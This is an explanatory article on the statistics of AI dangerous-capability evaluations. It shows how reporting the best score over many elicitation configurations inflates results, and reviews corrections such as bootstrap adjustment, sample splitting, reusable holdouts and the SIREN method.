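# Estimating worst-case AI capability after searching over many elicitation configurations

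## What a reported maximum measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would make serious harm easier, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work on a pathogen or breaking into well-defended computers. The model attempts a set of tasks, a grader marks each attempt, and the evaluator reports the share that succeeded. Companies run these tests on new models before release and sometimes during training, and government bodies run them too. The results inform decisions about safeguards. The industry's overview, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a company writes down in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards and then tests its models for them.

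OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one such document. It has two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI defines the levels in words, for example as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known biological threat. No test score measures that directly, so OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. These are scores, chosen beforehand, that suggest a model may have reached the level.

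OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, includes a test of 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols that contain a planted error. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took the same test, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 54%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert. Astra scored 41%, or 45% if its refusals are counted as successes. This adjustment can move a score past the threshold. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% without it and 90% with it. People make the final decision by weighing the scores together with expert judgement. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High.

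Showing that a model has a capability is easier than ruling it out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had reached that level, because it had discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. A demonstration like that is enough to show that a model has a capability, but ruling one out requires an upper estimate of what other people could get the model to do. Evaluators approach this estimate by searching for the conditions under which the model does best.

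A model's score on a test depends on the *configuration*, the complete way the model is run. Evaluators vary the prompt, for example by telling the model to plan first or to break the task into parts. They also vary the tools, such as a command line or internet access, and the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. They set different token budgets, which limit how long the model can work (tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes). They may also train the model further, which is called *fine-tuning*. Finding good configurations is called *elicitation*. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. OpenAI aims to match what the adversary in its threat model could extract, which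 means using the highest system settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, the best available scaffolds, and fine-tuning if it plans to release the model's weights.

After the search, the evaluator reports the best score. In one of the Astra tests, which involved predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the standard model scored 0.40 and a variant trained not to refuse scored 0.35. OpenAI's table lists 0.40, the maximum over the two candidates. The procedure is the same with dozens of prompts and scaffolds, but chance can inflate the maximum more.

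### Luck in the tasks and luck in the runs

The tasks in a suite usually stand in for a much larger class. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a suite's questions as a random draw from an unseen population. The *true score* of a configuration is then its success rate over unlimited fresh tasks of the same kind, with unlimited runs on each. A measured score differs from the true score for two reasons. The sampled tasks may be unusually easy or hard, and the model writes its answers partly at random, so it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise, and their variances add up to the total variance.

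The *standard error* is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one if the whole test were repeated many times with new tasks and new runs. For pass-or-fail tasks with one run each, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Astra's adjusted score of 45% on 108 questions has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points. A 95% *upper confidence limit* is calculated so that it lies above the true value in 95% of such repetitions. For a large suite, it is usually the measured score plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 53% here. The score is almost nine points below the 54% threshold, but the upper limit is less than one point below it. The threshold is based on nineteen people and is also noisy. This calculation of the upper limit assumes that the evaluator chose the configuration before seeing any scores.

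Averaging several runs of each task reduces the variance of the score, but only to a limit. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 1, two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of tasks and only more tasks can reduce it. In Wang's simpler example, two models answer without any randomness and get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Another hundred questions could easily reverse the order, because the standard deviation of such a count is 5. Wang makes an exception when only the specific questions matter, as in a driving test whose questions are public. In that case, only the run-to-run noise counts. The exception might cover a list of particular computer systems that somebody wants to defend, but it doesn't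 cover most dangerous-capability suites.

### The winner, the best on the list, and the best within reach

Suppose an evaluator lists some configurations, runs each on the same suite, and publishes the top score as the *reported maximum*. The *winner's true score* is the true score of the configuration that measured highest. The *searched maximum* is the highest true score on the list, which may belong to a different configuration. The *reachable maximum* is the highest true score that a specified adversary could get from the model, including with configurations nobody has tried. The evaluator observes only the reported maximum, not the other three quantities.

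For a list fixed before testing, and scores that are right on average for each configuration taken singly, two steps establish an order.

1. The winner is on the list, so its true score cannot exceed the highest true score on the list. This holds in every experiment and therefore on average.
2. Call the truly best configuration B. The top measured score is at least as high as B's measured score, because B was one of the candidates. B's measured score is right on average, because nobody picked B by looking at the data. The reported maximum is therefore, on average, at least as high as B's true score, which is the searched maximum.

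Together:

expected winner's true score ≤ searched maximum ≤ expected reported maximum

The right-hand inequality holds only on average. In a single experiment, B may do badly by chance while no other configuration does well, and the reported maximum then falls below the searched maximum.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, define the *winner's curse* as the expected value of the reported maximum minus the winner's true score. They study public leaderboards, where most entries are different models, but the same algebra applies to configurations of one model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that 0.9 points of this came from selection. Trying out prompts produces the same kind of bias, even though the model's parameters don't change. *A Methodological Guide on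 Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces this bias to using the same data to choose a prompt and to score it.

Step 2 does depend on the list of configurations being fixed in advance. In practice, evaluators often read one prompt's failures before writing the next, so luck in the earlier results affects which configurations they create. B's measured score may then be too high or too low on average, and the ordering can fail.

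The reachable maximum has no fixed place in the chain. If the adversary can run everything the evaluator ran, the reachable maximum is at least as high as the searched maximum, and the difference between them is the *elicitation gap*. Luck has also pushed the reported maximum above the searched maximum. The published number is too high for this adversary if that excess is larger than the elicitation gap, and too low if it is smaller. Suppose the searched maximum is 0.30 and the reported maximum is 0.42. The report is an overestimate for an adversary who can reach 0.35 and an underestimate for one who can reach 0.55, but the evaluator's scores are the same in both cases.

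An adversary can also be weaker than the evaluator, so the maximum capability they can reach may be below even the maximum the evaluator found. When OpenAI had Astra work on the browser and the operating system, it let the model direct up to 64 subagents at once, more than a lone amateur is likely to afford. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching elicitation effort to what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, and the AI Security Institute distinguishes malicious actors by technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power.

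### Best configuration, best attempt, any configuration

So far, "maximum" has meant the best suite score, which is the highest average over the tasks that any configuration achieved. Evaluators also take maxima task by task. Under *pass@k*, one configuration attempts every task k times, and a task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Alternatively, evaluators pool the whole search and count a task as solved if any configuration solved it. On the same runs, the pooled score is never lower than the best suite score, because the pool includes every task the best-scoring configuration solved.

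The share of tasks a model solves at least once can be much higher than its average success rate. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on ten long hacking scenarios. According to OpenAI, the model solved nine of the ten at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, so the same runs could be reported as 90% or 59%. On another benchmark, which involves reverse-engineering compiled programs without their source code, Astra reached 99.2% at pass@4.

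How fast pass@k rises with k depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If every attempt at every task succeeds independently with probability s, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is 76% for s = 0.30 and four attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that pass@k is always lower than this when tasks have the same average success rate but differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest stays at 30% regardless of the number of attempts.

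A task-by-task maximum measures a real capability if the user can recognise a success. Someone who guesses blindly on four-option multiple-choice questions, with ten guesses per question, will hit the right answer at least once on 94% of them, but he cannot tell which guess was right. An attacker with ten candidate exploits can run them and see whether any works. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that without an additional signal, such as execution, tests or proof checking, more samples make a good answer more likely to appear but no easier to pick out. Bay and Yearick add that most fields have no sound checker, and that existing checkers often measure a proxy that a wrong answer can satisfy. Much of biology seems to fall in between. A novice with ten conflicting corrections to a protocol could in principle try them all at the bench, but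 each trial takes time and materials, so pass@10 overstates what he can do in a month.

To match a score pooled across configurations, an adversary needs the same ability to recognise success, and must also have all the configurations and be able to pay to run them. The best suite score is easier to use because he only has to know which configuration to run and accept whatever it produces. But his success rate will be that configuration's true score, which tends to be lower than the published figure.

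### Twenty equal configurations

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 configurations once each on the same 50 tasks, and every configuration has a true score of 0.30. The standard error of each measured score is the square root of 0.30 × 0.70 / 50, or about 0.065. Whichever configuration scores highest, its true score is 0.30, and the searched maximum is also 0.30.

If errors are independent, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the winner's average overestimate as the standard deviation of the noise times the expected highest of several draws, one per configuration, from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For twenty draws, the expected highest is about 1.87. The expected reported maximum is therefore 0.30 + 0.065 × 1.87, or about 0.42, which is 21 tasks solved where 15 would be typical. A single configuration would reach an indicative threshold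 of 0.40 by luck about 8% of the time, while the best of the twenty would reach it about 83% of the time.

The size of this inflation depends heavily on the errors being independent. An easy draw of tasks raises all twenty scores together, so it doesn't affect which one is highest. If half of the error variance is common to all the configurations, the expected maximum drops to about 0.39. If they all solve exactly the same tasks on every run, the twenty scores are identical and the expected maximum is 0.30, still uncertain by 0.065 but no longer inflated.

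Rerunning the tasks reduces only the noise that comes from variation between runs. If all 50 tasks are equally hard for every configuration, averaging four runs per task halves the standard error and lowers the expected maximum to 0.36. But if a scaffold happens to suit these 50 tasks better than it suits tasks in general, it keeps that advantage however often the evaluator repeats the test.

The expected reported maximum of 0.42 overstates the success rate of an attacker who must commit to a single configuration, which is 0.30. It understates the success rate of an attacker who can run all twenty configurations and see what works. That attacker succeeds whenever at least one configuration solves the task, which has probability 1 − 0.70^20, or 99.9%, if tasks are equally hard and runs are independent.

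### What people make of the number

Some argue that the reported maximum is too high, because selection favours lucky scores, and that evaluators should correct it downwards. Others accept that it is inflated but consider this the safer error, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. OpenAI considers the number too low and regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. A more optimistic view is that evaluators can estimate the capability they have missed from how scores rise as the search continues. The most sceptical view is that no upper bound exists until somebody specifies the adversary's budget, skill and type of access to the model.

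## The case that the reported maximum is too high

People who would correct the reported maximum downwards argue that the winning configuration will score lower, on average, on fresh tasks, even though the model has not changed. A company that reacts to the first score is partly reacting to luck. Comparisons between models can also be misleading, because someone who tries five configurations on last year's model and a hundred on this year's will tend to report progress even if the two are equally capable.

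### From oil leases to model scores

*Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (Capen, Clapp and Campbell, 1971) describes the effect. Oil companies bidding for a lease each estimate the value of the same tract. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one usually bids the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued.

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler pointed out that a single decision maker has the same problem even without rivals. Suppose three options are each worth exactly zero, and she estimates each with an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so she should expect to be disappointed by that much. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name "optimizer's curse" to their paper. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian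 remedy that adjusts every estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates.

Their paper appeared in the journal *Management Science*. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers that the journal published over a later decade on choosing policies from data. All but two estimated the benefit of the chosen policy with a method prone to the winner's curse.

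### The size of the inflation

The inflation has a simple formula when all configurations are equally good. Let K be the number of configurations and σ the standard error of one measured score. If any two configurations' errors have correlation ρ, the measured score of configuration i is

score(i) = true score + σ√ρ · C + σ√(1 − ρ) · U(i)

where C stands for the luck that all configurations share and U(i) for the luck particular to one, all of them independent draws from a standard normal distribution. C averages zero and doesn't affect which configuration wins, so the winner is the one with the highest U. Therefore

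expected inflation = σ · √(1 − ρ) · m(K)

where m(K) is the expected highest of K standard normal draws: 1.16 for 5 configurations, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table gives the result in percentage points for a true score of 30% and one run per task.

| Configurations | Correlation of errors | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 11.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 3.8 |
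| 100 | 0 | 25.7 | 16.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 3.6 |

The normal curve is only an approximation for small suites. With 100 independent configurations and 20 tasks, an exact binomial calculation gives 26.8 points instead of 25.7, so the top-scoring configuration typically solves 11 tasks when 6 would be average.

The inflation depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of configurations. Going from 20 configurations to 100 raises it by about a third, while going from 50 tasks to 500 cuts it by more than two thirds. A correlation of 0.9 between the configurations' errors would cut it as much as the tenfold increase in tasks. The number of configurations still matters when it changes between tests. With independent errors and 50 tasks, moving from 5 configurations to 100 raises the expected top score by almost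 nine points with no change in ability.

As a suite grows, the number of extra tasks solved by luck rises, but their share of the suite falls. The best of twenty independent configurations solves about 6 extra tasks by luck in a suite of 50 (about 12%) and about 19 in a suite of 500 (about 4%). *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) states the general law that the first fraction α of the observations produces a fraction √α of the total bias, so the first quarter produces half of it.

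### Near-ties and clear winners

The reported maximum is most inflated when all the configurations have the same true score. Luck alone then decides which one scores highest, so thezwinner's score has nearly always been raised by luck. A configuration that is far better than the rest wins whether its luck is good or bad, so its score is about right on average.

Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their earlier figures for how quickly the curse fades as the options' true values move apart. For three options with evenly spaced true values, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 for a tie to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation of noise apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. An error in their simulation had given 0.22, 0.05 and zero for those three spacings. A moderate lead therefore gives less protection than readers of the original paper would have thought.

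Xu and colleagues simulate two models on 500 tasks. When the true scores are 50% and 50.5%, the leading score averages 51.5%, but the leading model's true score averages only 50.3% because the weaker model leads 43% of the time. When the true scores are 50% and 60%, the inflation is less than 0.01 percentage points. Real leaderboards often resemble the near-tie. On data that *The Leaderboard Lottery* calibrated to a public leaderboard, the reported winner was the best model only 0 to 58% of the time.

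Most searches fall between a tie and a runaway winner, and part of the top score's advantage is then real. Suppose the true scores of the configurations are themselves spread in a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent. The winner's expected advantage over the average configuration splits into two parts:

luck = m(K) · σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

real gain = m(K) · τ² / √(σ² + τ²)

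In the earlier example of 20 configurations on 50 tasks, σ is 6.5 points. If τ is 10 points, the top score is about 22 points above the average configuration. About 16 of those points are real, because the search found a better way to run the model, and between 6 and 7 are luck. An evaluator should subtract only the luck, since subtracting the full 12.1 points in the table would also remove part of the real gain from elicitation.

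### Estimating the luck from the results

The formulas need the correlations and the true gaps, and the evaluator knows neither. Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation directly from the table of results, with one row per task and one column per model. Their method is a form of the *bootstrap*, a family of techniques in which the statistician treats the data in hand as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them. It works as follows:

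1. Draw m tasks at random from the N tasks in the suite, putting each one back before the next draw. Keep every model's result on each drawn task, so that the correlations between models survive. Xu and colleagues set m to N to the power 0.9, which is 268 for a suite of 500.
2. Score all the models on these m tasks and find the leader.
3. Subtract the leader's score on the full suite from its score on the drawn tasks. The full suite is standing in for the population, so this difference is pure selection luck.
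4. Repeat the draw thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a small sample is noisier than the full suite.
6. Subtract the result from the published top score.

The ordinary bootstrap, which draws all N tasks, underestimates how much luck raises the maximum when models are tied. If two models have the same true score, one will still lead on the suite by luck, typically by an amount comparable to the noise. The bootstrap treats the suite as the population, and therefore treats that lead as real. The leader then wins too often in the resamples, which makes the estimate of luck too low. A larger suite doesn't help, because the accidental lead and the resampling noise shrink at the same rate.

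Drawing only m of the suite's N tasks makes the resampling noise larger than the accidental lead, so tied models change rank between resamples, as they should. A real gap can still be detected if m is large enough. Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining bias becomes negligible relative to the original bias as the suite grows, provided m also grows and m/N shrinks toward zero. Their proof assumes a fixed list of models that fall into groups of exact ties, with clear gaps between the groups. At 500 tasks the method only partly corrects the bias, because drawing 268 makes the noise just 1.4 times as large.

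The method can also subtract too much. In the example with true scores of 50% and 60%, there is almost nothing to correct, but the bootstrap still subtracts 0.18 points on average. Drawing fewer tasks would increase this, to about 0.8 points with m = N^0.6.

### Fourteen leaderboards

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks in software engineering, customer service, instruction following and general answer quality. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 percentage points on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, to 3.86 on the 50 instruction-following tasks of LiveBench. It exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks.

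Two customer-service benchmarks, each with 114 tasks and seven models, show how much the correction to the maximum depends on whether one model clearly leads. The correction was 2.20 points on the retail benchmark, where five models were too close to separate, but 0.18 points on the telecom benchmark, where a model scoring 98% was almost alone in the lead. Some of that difference arises because scores near 100% have little room to vary.

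On SWE-bench Verified, the correction for the top position is 1.12 points. Xu and colleagues report 0.90 points because two entries tied for the lead, so they average the corrections for the first and second positions. If all 173 entries had been equally good and had independent errors, the inflation would have been nearly five points. The estimated inflation is much smaller because the entries differed in quality and shared errors. The 0.90-point correction is still larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025.

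To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. Each time, they picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other, where it would not benefit from the luck that helped it get picked. Across the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. The correction missed by more on some of the smallest suites. On LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks, the error fell only from 7.8 points to 3.2, and on a 50-task airline benchmark the correction overshot by 1.6 points. Each half of these two suites has only 25 tasks, and a correction is least reliable at such small sizes, which is also where it is most needed.

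They also simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores. The winner's score was too high by an average of 1.41 points before correction and 0.21 afterwards. The ordinary bootstrap left an average overestimate of 0.46 points. A Bayesian correction similar to Smith and Winkler's left 1.10, partly because it ignored the correlations between models. A correction based on splitting the tasks left only 0.06, but its results varied more from benchmark to benchmark. After the bootstrap correction, the typical error in a single benchmark was still 1.55 points, down from 1.97. Correcting for selection does not remove the ordinary noise from using a finite set of tasks. Accounting for that noise requires confidence intervals that also allow for the winner having been selected.

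The same theory gives the number of tasks an evaluator needs. Among near-ties, the inflation with N tasks is about δ/√N, where δ depends on the models and the tasks. Keeping it below a target ε therefore takes about (δ/ε)² tasks, so halving the target quadruples the number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, δ is about 25 percentage points. Limiting the expected inflation to two points takes roughly 160 tasks, one point takes 630, half a point 2,500, and a tenth of a point 63,000.

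### A hundred prompts for one model

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) is closer to elicitation than the leaderboards are, because its candidates are different prompts for the same model. It covers two small open models (1.5 and 3 billion parameters) and three text-classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, whether a sentence is subjective, and the topic of a news story. The experimenters stored the result of every prompt on every item, so they could replay the search many times with 1 to 100 prompts and 20 to 200 items and compare each winning prompt's score with its accuracy on other data.

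The inflation grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of items, as the formula predicts. It reached 8.8 percentage points for 100 prompts on 100 items of the subjectivity task.

By two estimates, a pool of 105 to 111 prompts was equivalent to only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model were the most redundant. Their effective number was about 2 to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14 to 24% for handwritten prompts and paraphrases. An evaluator who asks a model for a hundred new prompts may therefore inflate the maximum only a little by chance, but may also add little variety to the search.

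Taken literally, this effective number of three or four prompts seems too small to explain the largest observed inflation, 8.8 points. On 100 items the standard error is at most 5 points, so the best of three or four equally good, independent prompts would gain at most about 5 points by luck. A hundred prompts with a correlation of 0.5 would gain up to 8.9 points. The effective number seems better suited to comparing pools than to replacing K in the formula.

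The study compares six ways of reporting a winner. A correction that ignored the correlation and treated all the prompts as independent overshot so badly that it did worse than no correction. One based on the effective number matched or beat all the others on mean squared error. The study also examines how to divide a fixed number of model runs between items and prompts. Almost all the runs should go to more items where accuracy is already near its ceiling, but trying more prompts continues to help where there is room to improve.

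### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena was a website where people voted between two anonymous answers, and its operator turned the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models.

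To isolate the effect of luck, they submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. A 17-point gap means the higher-rated model would win about 52% of decided votes. Arena, which operates the site, replied that the two confidence intervals overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher of two such scores is selecting for lucky noise, so the published score tends to overstate the model's ability, an effect known as the winner's curse.

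The two sides disagreed more about the size of the gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. If 50 identical variants get 3,000 votes each, any gain comes from luck alone. Singh and colleagues put that gain at 17.7 points, and Arena puts it at about 11. Singh and colleagues used an approximation that runs high; using m(50) = 2.25 instead gives about 14 points.

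The objection about real differences is sound. Suppose the 50 variants truly differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of Singh and colleagues' examples. By the formulas above, the winner scores about 47 points above the average variant, and only about 4 of those points come from luck. The other 43 may be unfair to a rival who could submit only one model, but they reflect what the published model can do. A safety evaluator wants to find the best configuration, so these real gains are the purpose of the search.

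Arena could also remove the luck from the winner's score, because votes that arrive after the winner is chosen play no part in the selection. When a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A fixed suite of tasks provides no new data of this kind unless the evaluator writes more tasks or holds some back.

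### Carrying the numbers over to dangerous capabilities

None of these studies tested a dangerous-capability suite. The arithmetic applies to the maximum of any set of noisy scores, but the size of the inflation depends on the suite and the search.

Small test suites push the reported maximum up. OpenAI's biology tests for Astra had 108 and 60 questions, and Irregular's long hacking test had ten scenarios. Related tasks push it up further, because ten scenarios built on similar networks provide less information than ten unrelated ones. When Xu and colleagues accounted for the telecom tasks falling into three types of customer issue, the telecom correction rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points, although three groups are too few for a firm estimate.

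Selection inflates the maximum less when the real differences between configurations are large. A scaffold with a working command line may perform far better than one without, and if the evaluator tried only one such scaffold, little of its lead comes from selection. Inflation becomes a concern again at the end of the search, when the evaluator is choosing among twenty small variations on the best scaffold.

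Bias is harder to estimate when a search learns from earlier results. Xu and colleagues warn that such adaptation can add bias beyond what their method estimates, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose repeatedly splitting the tasks to handle it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* offers some encouraging evidence. On all three tasks, its stored results reproduced the inflation of a live search that generated new prompts from successful ones. Those tasks were short classifications, though, and an engineer who spends a week rebuilding a scaffold around the failures on ten hacking scenarios can fit the scaffold much more closely to those scenarios.

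A correction of this kind estimates the winner's true score, which can be lower than the searched maximum. The gap is only about 0.2 points in Xu and colleagues' near-tie, but it grows when a noisy suite leads the evaluator to pick a configuration well below the best one tried. Even a perfect correction would then understate the success rate of someone who finds the better configuration on the same list.

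## Choosing a configuration on some tasks and scoring it on others

Instead of estimating the luck in a top score and subtracting it, an evaluator can keep the luck out by choosing the winner on some tasks and scoring it on others. This method, *sample splitting*, has four steps:

1. Before the search, divide the tasks at random into a search part and a scoring part.
2. Try any number of configurations on the search part, reading the failures and rewriting the scaffold as needed.
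3. Choose one configuration and freeze all of it, including the token budget and the grading rules.
4. Run it on the scoring part and report that score.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps separate development and test suites for the same reason.

The score from step 4 is an unbiased estimate of the winner's true score. The scoring tasks had no influence on the choice, so they are an ordinary random draw for the frozen configuration, and the usual standard error and upper confidence limit apply. This holds however many configurations the evaluator tried, and even if each prompt was based on the previous one's failures.

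### Fair to the winner, low for the best

The chosen configuration's true score can't exceed the highest true score among the configurations searched, so the split score is not an upper estimate of that maximum. Van Hasselt proved in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) that the split score is too low on average whenever the search might pick a configuration that isn't the best. If all the configurations are equally good, which is when the reported maximum is most inflated, the split score is right on average because the search can't pick a worse one.

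No formula removes the problem entirely, because in general the highest true score has no unbiased estimator. An estimator's average value changes smoothly as the true scores change, but the highest true score has a kink where one configuration overtakes another, so the two can't be equal for all possible true scores.

The earlier example had 20 configurations with independent errors on 50 tasks, and their true scores averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The reported maximum averaged about 52%, and the searched maximum was about 49%. The table shows the results for the same configurations when the evaluator splits the suite instead.

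| Tasks for search | Tasks for scoring | Winner's average true score | Distance from the score to its 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 41% | 13 points |
| 25 | 25 | 44% | 16 points |
| 40 | 10 | 45% | 26 points |

With an even split, the expected score is about five points below the searched maximum, while the naive maximum is less than four points above it. Splitting therefore replaces an overestimate with a larger underestimate. Van Hasselt proves that such cases exist for every variant of the method.

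The upper limit covers the winner's true score about 95% of the time, but if the winner is five points worse than the best configuration on the list, it covers the best configuration's true score only about 87% of the time. The limit is also wide. With an even split of the 50 tasks, it is 16 points above the score, compared with less than 12 if one configuration were scored on all 50. An even split of Irregular's ten hacking scenarios would leave five for scoring, so each would be worth 20 points.

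Splitting is therefore better for showing that a model has a capability than for ruling it out. If the split score is clearly above a threshold, the evaluator has a specific configuration that will probably score above it on new tasks too. But if the split score is below the threshold, another configuration on the list may still exceed it.

### Averaging over many splits

The score from a single split also depends on how the tasks were randomly divided. Even with the same winner and the same stored results, the score on a random 25 of the 50 tasks typically differs from the score on all 50 by about seven points. An evaluator who keeps drawing new splits until he likes the result reintroduces selection.

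Zhang and colleagues had a small model write programs at 18 levels of randomness and reported scores on 64 tasks. A score from a single split of the tasks typically differed from a reference value by 4.3 points, but errors in the two directions cancelled, so the average score was within about 0.1 points of the reference. Averaging over repeated splits reduced the typical error to 1.9 points.

*Cross-fitting* uses every task for scoring. With five parts, the evaluator chooses a winner on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for scoring once. Different rounds may produce different winners, so the average of the five scores describes the procedure "search on 40 tasks and take the leader" rather than a particular configuration. Its standard error is also harder to calculate, because the evaluator uses each task to choose winners in the other four rounds.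 Van Hasselt also considers the reverse, choosing on one part and scoring on the other four. This gives a less variable average but a worse winner, so the average falls further below the searched maximum.

Strictly, the evaluator should repeat the whole search in every round, because otherwise the tasks used to score a configuration may already have shaped it. An automated tuner can restart from scratch, and Zhang and colleagues reran theirs 20 times for one five-part comparison. A human engineer who has read the failures on all 50 tasks can't restart without that knowledge. For hand-built scaffolds, cross-fitting can prevent bias from choosing the best one on a list, but only if the engineer developed the list on other tasks.

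### Returning to the held-out tasks

The guarantee covers one use of the scoring tasks. An evaluator who sees a disappointing score, improves the scaffold and scores again has begun to search on them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a *reusable holdout* for this situation. The evaluator works freely on the search tasks but can reach the held-out results only through a program, Thresholdout, which handles each new configuration as follows:

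1. It compares the configuration's average score on the search tasks with its average on the held-out tasks.
2. If the gap is below a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the search score. The evaluator learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

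An evaluator can fit a scaffold to the held-out tasks only by using what she learns about them, and most of these answers reveal very little. The number of configurations she can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out tasks, but the number of times her search scores can be badly wrong grows only with the square of that number. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) emphasises this second limit and proposes an alternative.

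The proof requires far more data than a dangerous-capability suite contains. Suppose the evaluator wants answers within ten points of the truth for 100 configurations, with 95% confidence. Under the theorem's constants, she needs about 1.4 million held-out tasks, even with a budget of one. If she had fixed all 100 configurations beforehand, about 415 tasks would be enough by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. Thresholdout may work with much smaller holdouts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

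A simpler result by Dwork and colleagues is more useful at this scale. If everything the evaluator has learned from the held-out tasks fits into k yes-or-no answers, at most 2^k sets of answers could have led to her next configuration, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh tasks. Suppose a colleague runs the held-out tasks and tells her only whether each of four configurations passed a threshold. To keep the error rate for a fifth configuration at 5%, she needs a limit with an error rate of 5%/16, or about 0.3%. That limit is 2.7 standard errors above the score instead of 1.6. In the example with 25 scoring tasks, it is 27 points above the score instead of 16.

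### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues' own method, SIREN, combines repeated splits with a gentler way of choosing. It is meant for automated searches over prompts and programs, and works in five steps:

1. A tuner searches on a development pool and leaves a shortlist of configurations, which the evaluator freezes.
2. The evaluator runs the whole shortlist on a separate evaluation pool and stores every result.
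3. SIREN splits the evaluation pool in half at random, ten times. In each split, it scores the shortlist on one half and converts the scores into weights.
4. It applies the weights to the shortlist's scores on the other half, and averages the results over the splits.
5. It computes an interval by bootstrap.

The weights come from the *softmax* function, which gives a configuration with score s a weight proportional to exp(s/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. When T is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring configuration, as in ordinary "hard" selection. When T is large, the weights are almost equal.

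To compute the interval, SIREN calculates how much each task contributed to the final estimate, through both its effect on the weights and its held-out scores. It multiplies each task's contribution by a random draw from a bell curve, adds up the results, and repeats this 2,000 times to see how much the total varies. In each repetition, a task has the same multiplier across all ten splits, because reusing a task doesn't add independent data. In a simulation with 500 tasks and ten configurations, going from one split to five narrowed the interval by 22%, and going from five to ten narrowed it by only another 4%.

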